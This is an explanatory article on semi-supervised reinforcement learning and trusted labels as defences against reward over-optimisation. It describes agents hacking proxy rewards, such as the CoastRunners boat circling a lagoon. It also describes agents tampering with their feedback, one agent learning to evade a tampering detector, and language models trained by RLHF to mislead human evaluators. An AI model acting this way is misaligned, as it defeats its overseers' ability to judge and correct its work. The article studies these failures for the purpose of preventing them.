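# Semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to avoid over-optimising a reward function

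## What semi-supervised reinforcement learning is, and the problem it addresses

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI agent when it is impractical to judge its work properly every time. The agent attempts a task repeatedly and finds out how well it really did on only a few attempts, but it has to do well on all of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the setting in 2016. It was attractive partly because training would need fewer careful judgements. It was also attractive for safety, because a few careful judgements might let designers use easily measured signs of success, such as a user pressing a button, without training an agent to pursue those signs for their own sake.

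### Rewards and proxies

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns by trial and error to get higher rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) sets out the standard formal version, in which the agent observes a state s at each step and takes an action a. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training changes the policy. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as one game, one cleaning of an office or, for a language model, one response to a prompt.

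All of this assumes that the reward is the right one. The true reward is the measure of success that the designers want maximised, and it may be slow to work out or hard to write down. So designers often train on a proxy reward, a signal that is easy to compute and usually tracks the true reward, but that an agent can raise without raising the true reward.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn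 in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The agent also lost every race, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They compare the score with the true reward. The two agree on most routes, but in the lagoon loop the score is high and the true reward is zero. This error does more harm than ordinary noise in a reward, which averages out over many episodes. The score is wrong in the same direction on every lap, so more laps only reinforce the agent's mistake.

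Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers also call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy reward. The warning sign in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is a training step t at which

Ĵ(π_{t+1}) > Ĵ(π_t) while J(π_{t+1}) < J(π_t).

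The test misses exploits that are present from the beginning and those that raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. It is also difficult to apply in practice, because J can't be determined from the proxy, so detecting such a step requires a separate measurement of the true reward.

A proxy reward that works well at first can fail when a system is trained hard on it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, link this to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot ordinarily uses bleach in proportion to the cleaning it does, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. With enough training on that reward, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking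 in the Era of Large Models*, describe a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Later, the policy starts producing kinds of output that the evaluator's own training data barely covered, and superficial features such as length or an agreeable tone can determine the reward.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a small example of over-optimisation in legal reasoning. The proxy reward favoured surface features of legal writing and did not penalise the model for failing to commit to an answer. After training, the model wrote longer responses with more citations and jargon, and was persistently non-committal. On 84 held-out examples, the share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for all of the drop in accuracy. When the model did answer, it was right somewhat more often than before, though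 this is based on few answers, so it may well have kept the ability to answer correctly and lost only the incentive to do so.

### The 2016 definition

Amodei and colleagues gave the name scalable oversight to the wider problem of training an agent on an objective that is impractical to evaluate often. For the cleaning robot, the objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training episode, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in, or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. One way to do this is to combine a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy. Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for thinking about this approach, drawing heavily on an informal essay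 by their co-author Christiano.

Christiano's definition divides episodes into labelled ones, in which the agent learns its reward as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and unlabelled ones, in which it does not. A trusted label is a resource-intensive evaluation that the designers treat as the true reward, and the label rate ρ is the fraction of episodes that receive one. Performance, J(π), is the average true reward over all episodes, labelled and unlabelled. If ρ is 0.01, 99 percent of episodes are unlabelled, so an agent that behaves well only in labelled episodes performs poorly overall.

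Episodes can receive labels at random, each with the same fixed probability, or the agent can request labels, which researchers call active learning. In active learning, a good agent learns quickly and makes few requests. Amodei and colleagues thought the active case was more interesting.

The obvious method is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the rest. This works but is slow, because with ρ at 0.1 the agent learns from only about one episode in ten. The challenge is to use the unlabelled episodes to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label. Amodei and colleagues listed several candidate algorithms, including a model that predicts the missing rewards, and suggested starting with labels on a random 10 percent of episodes in simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

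### Hidden rewards and rare rewards

Unlabelled episodes differ from the older problem of rare or delayed rewards. In an unlabelled episode, the agent earns a reward that counts towards its performance, but the learner never sees it. When rewards are only rare or delayed, the learner sees all of them. A chess program may make forty moves before it learns that it has won, but the zeros it receives before then are its actual rewards.

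A missing reward is therefore different from a reward of zero, but how much the difference matters depends on which rewards are missing. If rewards are missing at random, a learner that treats them as zeros will scale each policy's average reward by the same factor ρ, so it will learn from noisier data but still rank the policies correctly. If the agent's actions affect whether its reward is observed, treating missing rewards as zeros can badly distort the ranking. When rewards are positive, it teaches the agent to prefer actions whose rewards are observed.

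Parisi and colleagues give an example of the second situation. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent can push a button, for a penalty, to make the coins' rewards visible. If it collects a coin without pushing the button, it earns the reward but observes only a symbol meaning "unobservable". The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but to learn this the agent has to push the button at some point and take the penalty. Many exploration methods are optimistic, which means they treat an untested option as good until experience corrects the estimate. An optimistic agent in this corridor goes to the small coin, which is closer, and keeps going there because it never observes a reward that would correct its estimate.

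Parisi and colleagues then made rewards frequent by putting a visible penalty in every empty cell, proportional to its distance from the large coin, so that the agent had informative feedback all along the corridor. The optimistic agent still took the small coin, because that ended the penalties sooner. Frequent visible rewards do not make up for a few hidden ones in the wrong places. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task "hopeless" if the reward never becomes visible.

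### Unlabelled episodes with and without a proxy

Researchers use the name semi-supervised reinforcement learning for two settings that raise rather different worries.

In one form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, unlabelled episodes carry no reward, and the agent must infer the value of what it did in them from the labelled episodes. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on reasoning tasks this way, with true rewards on 20 percent of attempts and predicted rewards on the rest. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 96.6 percent of its fully labelled performance, and a model with 3 billion reached 97.3 percent. The main concern here is efficiency.

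In the other setting, unlabelled episodes come with a proxy reward that is easy to compute. *TraPO* (2025) is a recent example, also with language models. The model's reward depends on the known answer when a question has one, and otherwise on self-consistency, which is roughly how well the model's own attempts agree with one another. Attempts can agree and still be wrong, so exploitation is a concern from the start, and the labelled questions are meant to keep the model's answers to the unlabelled ones correct.

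The safety argument in the proxy setting depends on whether the agent receives the proxy as reward or only observes it, as it might observe dirt on a floor. *TraPO* uses self-consistency as reward during training. Amodei and colleagues instead imagined an agent learning Atari games from a handful of true rewards while relying almost entirely on the score on the screen. The agent sees that score only as pixels and has to discover that they predict reward. In a harder version of the test, it could alter the displayed score without altering the real one. Christiano's argument is about signals that the agent observes, so a designer who uses the proxy as reward on most episodes needs another argument, or a correction to that reward.

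### The reward button

Christiano's example is a user who presses a button each time the agent does a task well. In a conventional design the presses are the reward, and training pushes the agent towards whatever produces more of them. Doing the tasks well produces presses, but so does flattering the user, deceiving the user, or getting hold of the button. If one of those is easier than the work, the agent gains by switching to it. This is the same problem as in the lagoon example, except that the reward comes from a person instead of from targets.

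Suppose the agent's reward instead comes from a person who occasionally evaluates an episode carefully. The user still presses the button in every episode. A press gives the agent no reward, but it helps predict what the careful evaluation would find.

As an invented example, suppose the agent does 70 percent of its tasks well, and the user presses the button after 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. The chance that a task went well is then about 95 percent after a press and about 21 percent without one. An agent with only a few true labels can learn a great deal from that signal. If it then finds a trick that gets a press every time, the chance of good work given a press drops to 70 percent, the same as it would be without the button. The agent gains nothing from the trick and loses its best source of information, because a press no longer helps it distinguish good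 work from bad.

The first part of that conclusion, that the agent gains nothing by forcing a press, follows directly from where its reward comes from. The second part, that it gains by keeping the presses accurate, is less secure because it also requires the agent to be able to use them, either by checking with the user partway through a task or by learning from them over later episodes. A policy that acts once and keeps no memory would gain nothing from influencing the button in either direction.

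Amodei and colleagues go further and suggest that a reliable but sparse measure of true approval may encourage an agent to communicate and be transparent, because it benefits from easily obtained feedback about how its decisions will eventually be rated. Their cleaning robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts a detailed human evaluation quite well, and later that looking for visible dirt is an easier but less accurate substitute for asking. It could then learn to clean from very few detailed evaluations. Suppose the robot hides a mess under the rug and the user, looking round, is pleased. This would count as a success if the reward were the user's pleasure, but if the reward is the detailed evaluation, hiding the mess only stops the user's reaction from predicting the reward, so the robot should avoid it.

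The same reasoning applies to the boat. An evaluator who watched it circle the lagoon once would have given it a score of zero. OpenAI thought that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have prevented the circling.

### What the argument takes for granted

The careful evaluation has to be trustworthy. Whoever inspects the office must look under the rug, and the robot must not be able to get a better evaluation by influencing the inspector than by cleaning. Otherwise the evaluation has the same flaw as the button and takes more effort.

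The agent must also be unable to predict which episodes will be labelled. A robot that knew it was inspected only on Fridays could hide the mess on other days without being penalised. Two of Christiano's essays on Arbital describe how to meet this requirement. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback, and consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, with a probability of perhaps 0.001 percent. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that the choice to label comes after the system has made its decision. If the system cannot predict that choice, there can be no noticeable difference between labelled and unlabelled cases. Active learning is hard to reconcile with this requirement, because an agent that asks for a label knows that one is coming.

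Finally, the learner must do something other than maximise its own estimate of the reward. The natural way to use a few labels is to train a reward model on them and then train the policy on the model's predictions for other episodes. Because button presses went with good evaluations in the labelled episodes, the model will score presses highly, and a policy that maximises its output will again seek presses. Treating the easily obtained signal purely as evidence is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that does so can do as badly as one that simply maximises the signal, if it cannot learn where the signal is wrong.

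## Checking that a few trusted labels can reveal the true reward

Whether an agent can learn where its reward signal is wrong depends on where its evidence comes from. Designers can therefore check, before training starts, whether the trusted labels they plan to collect could reveal the true reward. If those labels could not, a better learning algorithm will not help.

### The corrupt-reward model

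Everitt and colleagues take the standard formal version of reinforcement learning and give every state two rewards, both between 0 and 1. One is the true reward, R(s). The observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives. A corruption function C connects the two:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

The full name of the model is a corrupt reward Markov decision process. In most states, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. The exception in the running example is the shower, where a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor and C_s turns every true reward into 1. The agent knows neither R nor C and sees only R̂.

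The measure of performance is regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than a policy chosen with full knowledge of R and C. Average regret per step is between 0 and 1. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across all the worlds the designers consider possible, so a low value guarantees low regret in each of those worlds.

### Worlds that look the same to the agent

If the designers rule out no combination of true reward and corruption, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues proved this result and call it a no-free-lunch theorem.

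The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first undoes the reversal: C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward is then C_s(R(s)), the same as before. Since the agent sees the same things in both worlds, it acts the same way in both. Over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so it can't do better in one without doing worse in the other. The robot may suspect that the reward for showering is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but its observations fit equally well with a world in which the reward for cakes is corrupt and the reward for showering is real.

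With no restriction on C, the observed reward has no connection to the true one, so the theorem is hardly surprising. The next result is more troubling because it holds even under generous assumptions. It assumes that the designers have made certain states safe, meaning free of corruption, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

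A Bayesian agent in this setting starts with probabilities over the possible worlds, updates them on everything it sees and maximises the expected true reward. It treats the observed reward only as evidence. Its worst-case regret per step can still be 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, it may collect 0.01 per step when it could have collected 1.

This happens because, once the agent has explored everything, it settles in the state that looks best. (This is true for almost all starting probabilities, except a few that are very even.) In some possible world, the agent would make the same observations, but that state would have a true reward of 1/n and the state that looked worst would have a true reward of 1. Only two states have to be corrupt for this. The agent learns nothing by going back to either of them, because it sees the same false reward again.

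The proof holds for any number of safe states. A safe laboratory doesn't help the robot if all it learns there is the reward for being in the laboratory.

### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the reward observed there is inflated, the agent never gets evidence to the contrary. Everitt and colleagues propose solving this with decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a report R̂_s(s′) about the reward of a state s′ that may differ from s.

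A supervisor in the laboratory can provide a trusted label by evaluating what the robot did in the shower, or the robot can ask someone in the kitchen. The robot has to receive the label where the shower no longer affects its sensors, because a label that arrives through the short-circuited sensor is as corrupt as the ordinary reward.

Their smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, and any report that the agent receives in a corrupt state may be false. The agent has observed a reward of 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂. An ordinary agent saw the 0 while in s₁ and the 1 while in s₂. A decoupled agent received both reports in both states. There are four possibilities for the true rewards, and each requires certain states to be corrupt:

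| True rewards of s₁ and s₂ | Corrupt states required, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states required, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 0 and 0 | s₂ | s₁ and s₂ |
| 1 and 1 | s₁ | s₁ and s₂ |
| 1 and 0 | s₁ and s₂ | s₁ and s₂ |

Since two corrupt states are impossible here, the decoupled agent knows that the true rewards are 0 and 1. The ordinary agent can rule out only the last row. It would still lose nothing by choosing s₂, which happens to be at least as good as s₁ in every remaining row. But if two states may be corrupt, the same kind of uncertainty can produce the near-total regret described above.

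The general theorem is that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can receive reports about that state in either at least one safe state or more than 2q states. The agent can believe any report it receives in a safe state. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and since at most q of the reports are false, the true ones outnumber them. Under the same conditions, the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero.

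The two-state example meets neither condition. Neither state is safe, and with q = 1 the vote would need three states. The agent could work out the answer only because its reports agreed. If it had received a 1 for s₂ in one state and a 0 in the other, it could not have determined which was correct.

The condition about safe states is the practical one for trusted labels. A single trustworthy place for evaluation is enough if its labels cover every situation that matters, including those where the proxy reward is too high, such as when the racing boat is in the lagoon.

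The theorem does not establish that a few labels are enough. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has received a report of every state's reward from every state. The expected time this takes is at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and D is the expected length of the longest necessary journey between two states. With four actions and D = 10, the factor |A|^(2D) alone is about a trillion. The agent also learns about each state separately, without generalising between them. A language model rarely produces the same long response twice, so a few labels can reveal its true reward only to the extent that the learner generalises well from them. Everitt and colleagues left infinite state spaces as an open question. Their theorem also doesn't cover an agent that behaves differently when it can tell that someone is judging it.

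### Why cheap data cannot replace every label

Trusted labels are expensive, but *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proves that in some circumstances no amount of proxy data can replace them. The learner in that paper sees a free proxy in every episode. It can also pay for audits, which reveal hidden facts during an episode, and for verification, which afterwards reveals how well the task went on a scale from 0 to 1. Verification serves as the trusted label, although it may give the reverse of the truth with a known probability η below one half.

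Proposition 3 concerns two worlds in which every policy produces the same distribution of proxy values, audit replies and other observations, but success in one world is failure in the other. The best policy has the same value, V*, in both worlds. In at least one of them, a learner that obtains no verification has a probability of at least 1/2 of ending up with a policy that falls short of V* by at least V* − 1/2.

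The mirror argument applies again. Without verification, the learner's data have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does its choice of policy. Any policy's values in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so its shortfalls from V* add up to at least 2V* − 1, and in at least one world the shortfall is at least V* − 1/2. If the best policy succeeds 90 percent of the time, that shortfall is at least 0.4, so the learner's policy succeeds at most half the time in that world.

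Designers who already know whether the proxy indicates success or failure can rule out one of the two worlds, and Wang notes that verification is unnecessary when other observations identify the outcome. Designers often know this about ordinary behaviour, since people generally press the button because the agent has done something useful. But training produces behaviour that nobody has seen before, and designers may have no basis for judging whether a press still means success. Labels matter most for this new behaviour, but designers don't need many of them. In a language-model experiment by Wang, labels on 5 percent of responses were enough to prevent exploitation of the proxy.

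*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) compares two worlds whose rewards differ only in a subset of contexts, where the feedback is misspecified. A learner that can make only a limited number of informative queries cannot reliably tell the worlds apart, so it loses value. An oracle that identifies the contexts in this subset removes this limitation. Nobody has such an oracle for a real task, but a designer who knows even roughly where evaluators go wrong can spend money on better labels there.

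An agent may also fail to use evidence that is sufficient in principle. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tests language models in the corrupt-reward setting, giving them a single verified record from which to diagnose the reward channel. The models were better at detecting a corrupt channel than at recognising an honest one. They also sometimes stated the right reasoning but still went for the immediate reward.

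### Decoupled feedback in an experiment

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested decoupling on neural-network agents that could physically interfere with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. The supervisor's approval takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to favour whichever action gets the most approval now. Training makes the queried action more or less likely according to the approval it received.

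Suppose that one available action presses a button that adds 100 to the score. In ordinary reinforcement learning the score belongs to the action that the agent took, so pressing the button earns 100 and becomes more likely. Under decoupled approval, the 100 goes to whatever the agent happened to ask about. Write δ(s, k) for the true approval of query k in state s, and c for the amount that tampering adds. The average update to the policy is then

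E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)].

The second term splits into a product because the query is independent of the action that caused the tampering. The last factor in this product is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update.

In the experiment, agents collected apples in a simulated 3D building. Small apples were worth 1. A large one, worth 10, lay behind a door that an agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent could push or throw. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever wrong by more than 10.

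| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that looks only at immediate approval has no reason to go out of its way to reach the blocks, though it will throw one it comes across. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18 to 6 percent. An agent that could not alter its rewards had the same rate, presumably because it knocked into the blocks by accident. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

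Simply penalising cheating can fail because an agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector had caught every episode of tampering in a test on a separate agent. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector strongly enough to end the episode.

The experiment is only partial evidence for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards and was available at every one of roughly 100 million steps. So the result supports decoupling when accurate labels are plentiful, but doesn't show what happens when they are scarce. Uesato and colleagues suggest using semi-supervised reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of feedback needed.

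The calculation also requires tampering to add the same amount for every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise approval of themselves in particular. A persuasive wrong answer from a language model seems to be an example, because an evaluator has to read the answer to judge it, and reading it misleads them.

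### Evaluators who are wrong

The learnability theorem is about reports corrupted in transmission. It assumes that whether a report is false depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on which state the report describes. A supervisor's mistakes can break this assumption. If the cleaning robot's inspector never looks under the rug, every report about a mess hidden there will be favourable, whether the robot receives it in the laboratory or the kitchen, so the majority vote will be unanimous but wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that misjudgements by the supervisor probably need different assumptions.

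Probably the most serious objection to the whole approach is that a few trusted labels may not reveal the true reward, and there is experimental evidence behind it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how well people evaluated a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the training reward comes from a model of human judgements. Training raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percent, depending on the task and the reward, but barely improved correctness. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on programming tasks. On question answering, it rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent with a task-specific reward and from 40.8 to 48.2 percent with a general one.

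An error rate of 58.5 percent on right-or-wrong judgements is worse than tossing a coin. Wang can allow for a verifier that is sometimes wrong because its error rate, η, is known and below one half. These evaluators' error rate rose above one half during training, so a learner that corrected for the rate measured beforehand would have drawn the wrong conclusions from their labels. When models trained on a better reward were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from models learning to exploit flaws in the training reward.

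Some evaluators make mistakes because they cannot see enough. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite the example of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. People judged it from video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The same problem can occur on a larger scale with language-model agents, whose actions and consequences take a lot of work to inspect in full. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats this as a game between an agent and a monitor that has only partial evidence. Most earlier tests of deception used fixed models, so they could reveal little about how deception changes as an agent trains repeatedly against the same evaluator.

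People may give wrong labels even with full information at the time of judging. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, in which people see what the system did but wrongly predict how it will turn out for them. For example, a customer may be delighted with a recommendation but disappointed when the product arrives.

The worst case is a task that lacks clear criteria for evaluation. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's main example is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe. When training rewards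 human approval on such a task, the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Adding reviewers may not help much because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, reviewers share biases. In the learnability theorem, q then grows with the number of reports, so an honest majority never forms.

### What defenders of the approach reply

One reply is that the objection applies to fewer tasks than it seems to. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) focus on fuzzy tasks that experts can judge well but don't have time to judge often. Their method trains a policy on a reward model that needs little expert time, periodically collects new written feedback from the expert, and updates the reward model before training continues.

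They tested it on two tasks, writing short stories and planning experiments in alignment research. They measured each method against the improvement a policy makes when the expert scores everything it produces. For stories, the best methods achieved about 80 percent of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For research plans, they achieved all of it with 10 times fewer. Training on an uncorrected proxy reward achieved only 8 percent of the improvement for stories and 39 percent for plans. The expert's written comments mattered, because in the story task a reward model trained only on numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps of each update.

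These results are good evidence that a policy can learn an evaluator's standards from a limited number of judgements. They can't show that the standards are right, because the "expert" was a stronger language model whose score was defined as the true reward. Ye and Benton acknowledge that this simplifies real expert preferences. The policy was also weaker than its evaluator, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry most about systems whose arguments people cannot follow.

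Lang and Forré would keep the flawed evaluators but interpret their feedback differently. If designers know that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. Formally, each feature of an episode has a strength, and the episode's true return is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the person values the feature. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths they *believe* are present, so designers who know those beliefs can infer the values from the feedback.

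Whether feedback reveals enough about the true reward depends on how varied the evaluator's beliefs are. If someone cares about clean floors and unbroken furniture, but always assumes that a robot which cleaned the floor also spared the furniture, their feedback reveals only the combined value of the two, not how they would rate a clean floor surrounded by broken chairs. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs, taken together, span every combination of features that can occur. They do not expect anyone to know these beliefs exactly, and show that a model flexible enough to cover the true beliefs can be sufficient. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and they have not tried this.

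*RLHS* addresses misprediction by having people give feedback after they see a simulation of the consequences. This makes the label better informed if the simulation is accurate.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two more general approaches and find gaps in both. Designers could train on similar tasks that are easier to judge and count on the ability to carry over to the hard task, but they cannot measure whether it has without judging the hard task. Or they could divide the hard task into easier questions. Some of those questions will still call for judgement, and the answers will have related errors that existing methods cannot combine.

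If no better label is available, designers can also train less hard on the one they have. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of the one with the highest. It works whatever the source of the error, including a mistaken supervisor. Under their generous assumptions, if a fraction f of states is corrupt, the average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt but 0.53 when one in ten is, so the method protects against rare errors but not against an evaluator who is often wrong. In a small grid world with four good squares and one corrupt square, a standard learning agent had an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The quantilising agent's true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold,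 but varied widely between runs.

A designer still needs to find out whether the evaluators for a particular task are good enough. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that are hard for the evaluators but have a known answer, such as questions that only a specialist can settle, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. The designer can then count how often the labels are wrong. The rise from 42.9 to 58.5 percent in question answering is a reason to repeat the count on the trained policy's outputs, because evaluators who were adequate at the start of training may not be by the end.

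## Learning from episodes that carry no reward

Even when the reward labels are good, most episodes don't have one. Those episodes show what the agent did and what happened next, but not how well it did. A learner that guesses the missing rewards may train the policy on its own errors.

### What an unlabelled episode can teach

Amodei and colleagues listed four options in 2016. The first is to train a reward model on the labelled episodes and use its predictions in the unlabelled ones, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. The second refines this by making the reward model more efficient to train, for example by letting the agent pick out striking events and ask what reward they earned. The other two use the unlabelled episodes to learn how the environment works, either by building an explicit model of it or by improving the agent's estimates of long-term value.

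Those estimates rest on a standard equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards. Every episode provides evidence about P, so only R(s, a) requires a label. Suppose a cleaning robot knows from labelled episodes that emptying the bin earns reward. If it finds a shorter way to the bin in an unlabelled episode, the value of every step along that route goes up.

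A reward model replaces the true reward with a learned one, which creates a new proxy for the policy to exploit, while learning how the environment works does not. A policy can also exploit errors in a model of the environment, but the agent can check that model in every episode by observing what happens next, whereas checking a predicted reward requires another label.

Guessing some rewards is hard to avoid in practice. To update Q on an unlabelled step, the learner needs a value for R(s, a), and in a large environment it will rarely have a label for that exact state and action. It can skip the step, assume a fixed reward such as zero, or predict the reward.

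In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared these three choices on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a small room. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only when it asks for monitoring, which carries a penalty of 0.2 a step, so it should stop asking once it has learned the task. With a reward model, the robot soon stopped asking. When it treated missing rewards as zero, it asked for monitoring all the time. When it skipped unlabelled steps, it asked whenever it watered a plant, presumably because it had learned only from watering under monitoring.

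The reward model also generalised to places the labels never covered. When rewards were visible only in the left half of the room, the robot watered the plants on the right about as well. Its observations did not justify this, because they were equally consistent with a world in which the plants on the right should stay dry. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti on the right, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. The robot never saw the penalty and watered the cacti at a similar rate, even though they looked different from the other plants.

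To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten of these and trained the policy on the one, or the five, that gave it the lowest scores. This time the monitored half contained cacti, and the other half contained some unfamiliar plants, one of which had a visual code exactly opposite to that of a cactus. With an ordinary reward model, the robot watered this plant about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half, although this varied widely between runs. The model had apparently learned to assign low reward to watering cacti and extrapolated to a very high reward for watering their opposite. The cautious policies watered this plant about a fifth as often without neglecting the ordinary ones.

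### Inferring a reward from the agent's own successes

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first practical algorithm for this problem that used deep neural networks. In this version, rewards are available only in some settings. A self-driving car, for example, might get rewards on closed courses but none on public roads, where it still has to drive well. This differs from Christiano's version, which labels episodes at random, because a car can easily tell a closed course from a motorway.

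Their method, semi-supervised skill generalization, borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from watching someone behave well. Usually the demonstrator is a human expert. Here it is the agent itself, in the settings where it had a reward to learn from:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning in the labelled settings, with a bonus for varied behaviour.
2. Record episodes from this policy to use as demonstrations.
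3. Run a second policy in the unlabelled settings and record what it does.
4. Adjust an inferred reward so that the demonstrations score highly compared with the other recorded episodes.
5. Train the second policy on the inferred reward, then go back to step 3.

The bonus in step 1 makes it possible to work backwards from behaviour to reward. A policy that maximises reward plus this bonus produces an episode τ with probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is the episode's total reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The better an episode is, the more often it occurs. Step 4 therefore looks for the reward function R̃ that makes the demonstrations most probable, by maximising

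log p(τ) = R̃(τ) − log Z

summed over the demonstrations. Nobody can add up exp(R̃) over all possible episodes, so Finn and colleagues estimate Z, up to a constant factor, from the recorded ones:

Z ≈ Σ_{τ′} exp(R̃(τ′)) / q(τ′),

where q(τ′) is the probability that the policy behind episode τ′ would produce it.

The first term raises the inferred reward of the demonstrations, and the second lowers the reward of whatever else scores well. This gives the method some protection against exploitation. If the second policy finds a trick whose inferred reward is too high, the trick appears in the recorded episodes and the next update lowers its reward. A reward model fitted once to the labels has no such correction. But the update penalises the trick because it differs from the demonstrations, so it would also penalise a good solution that the first policy never found.

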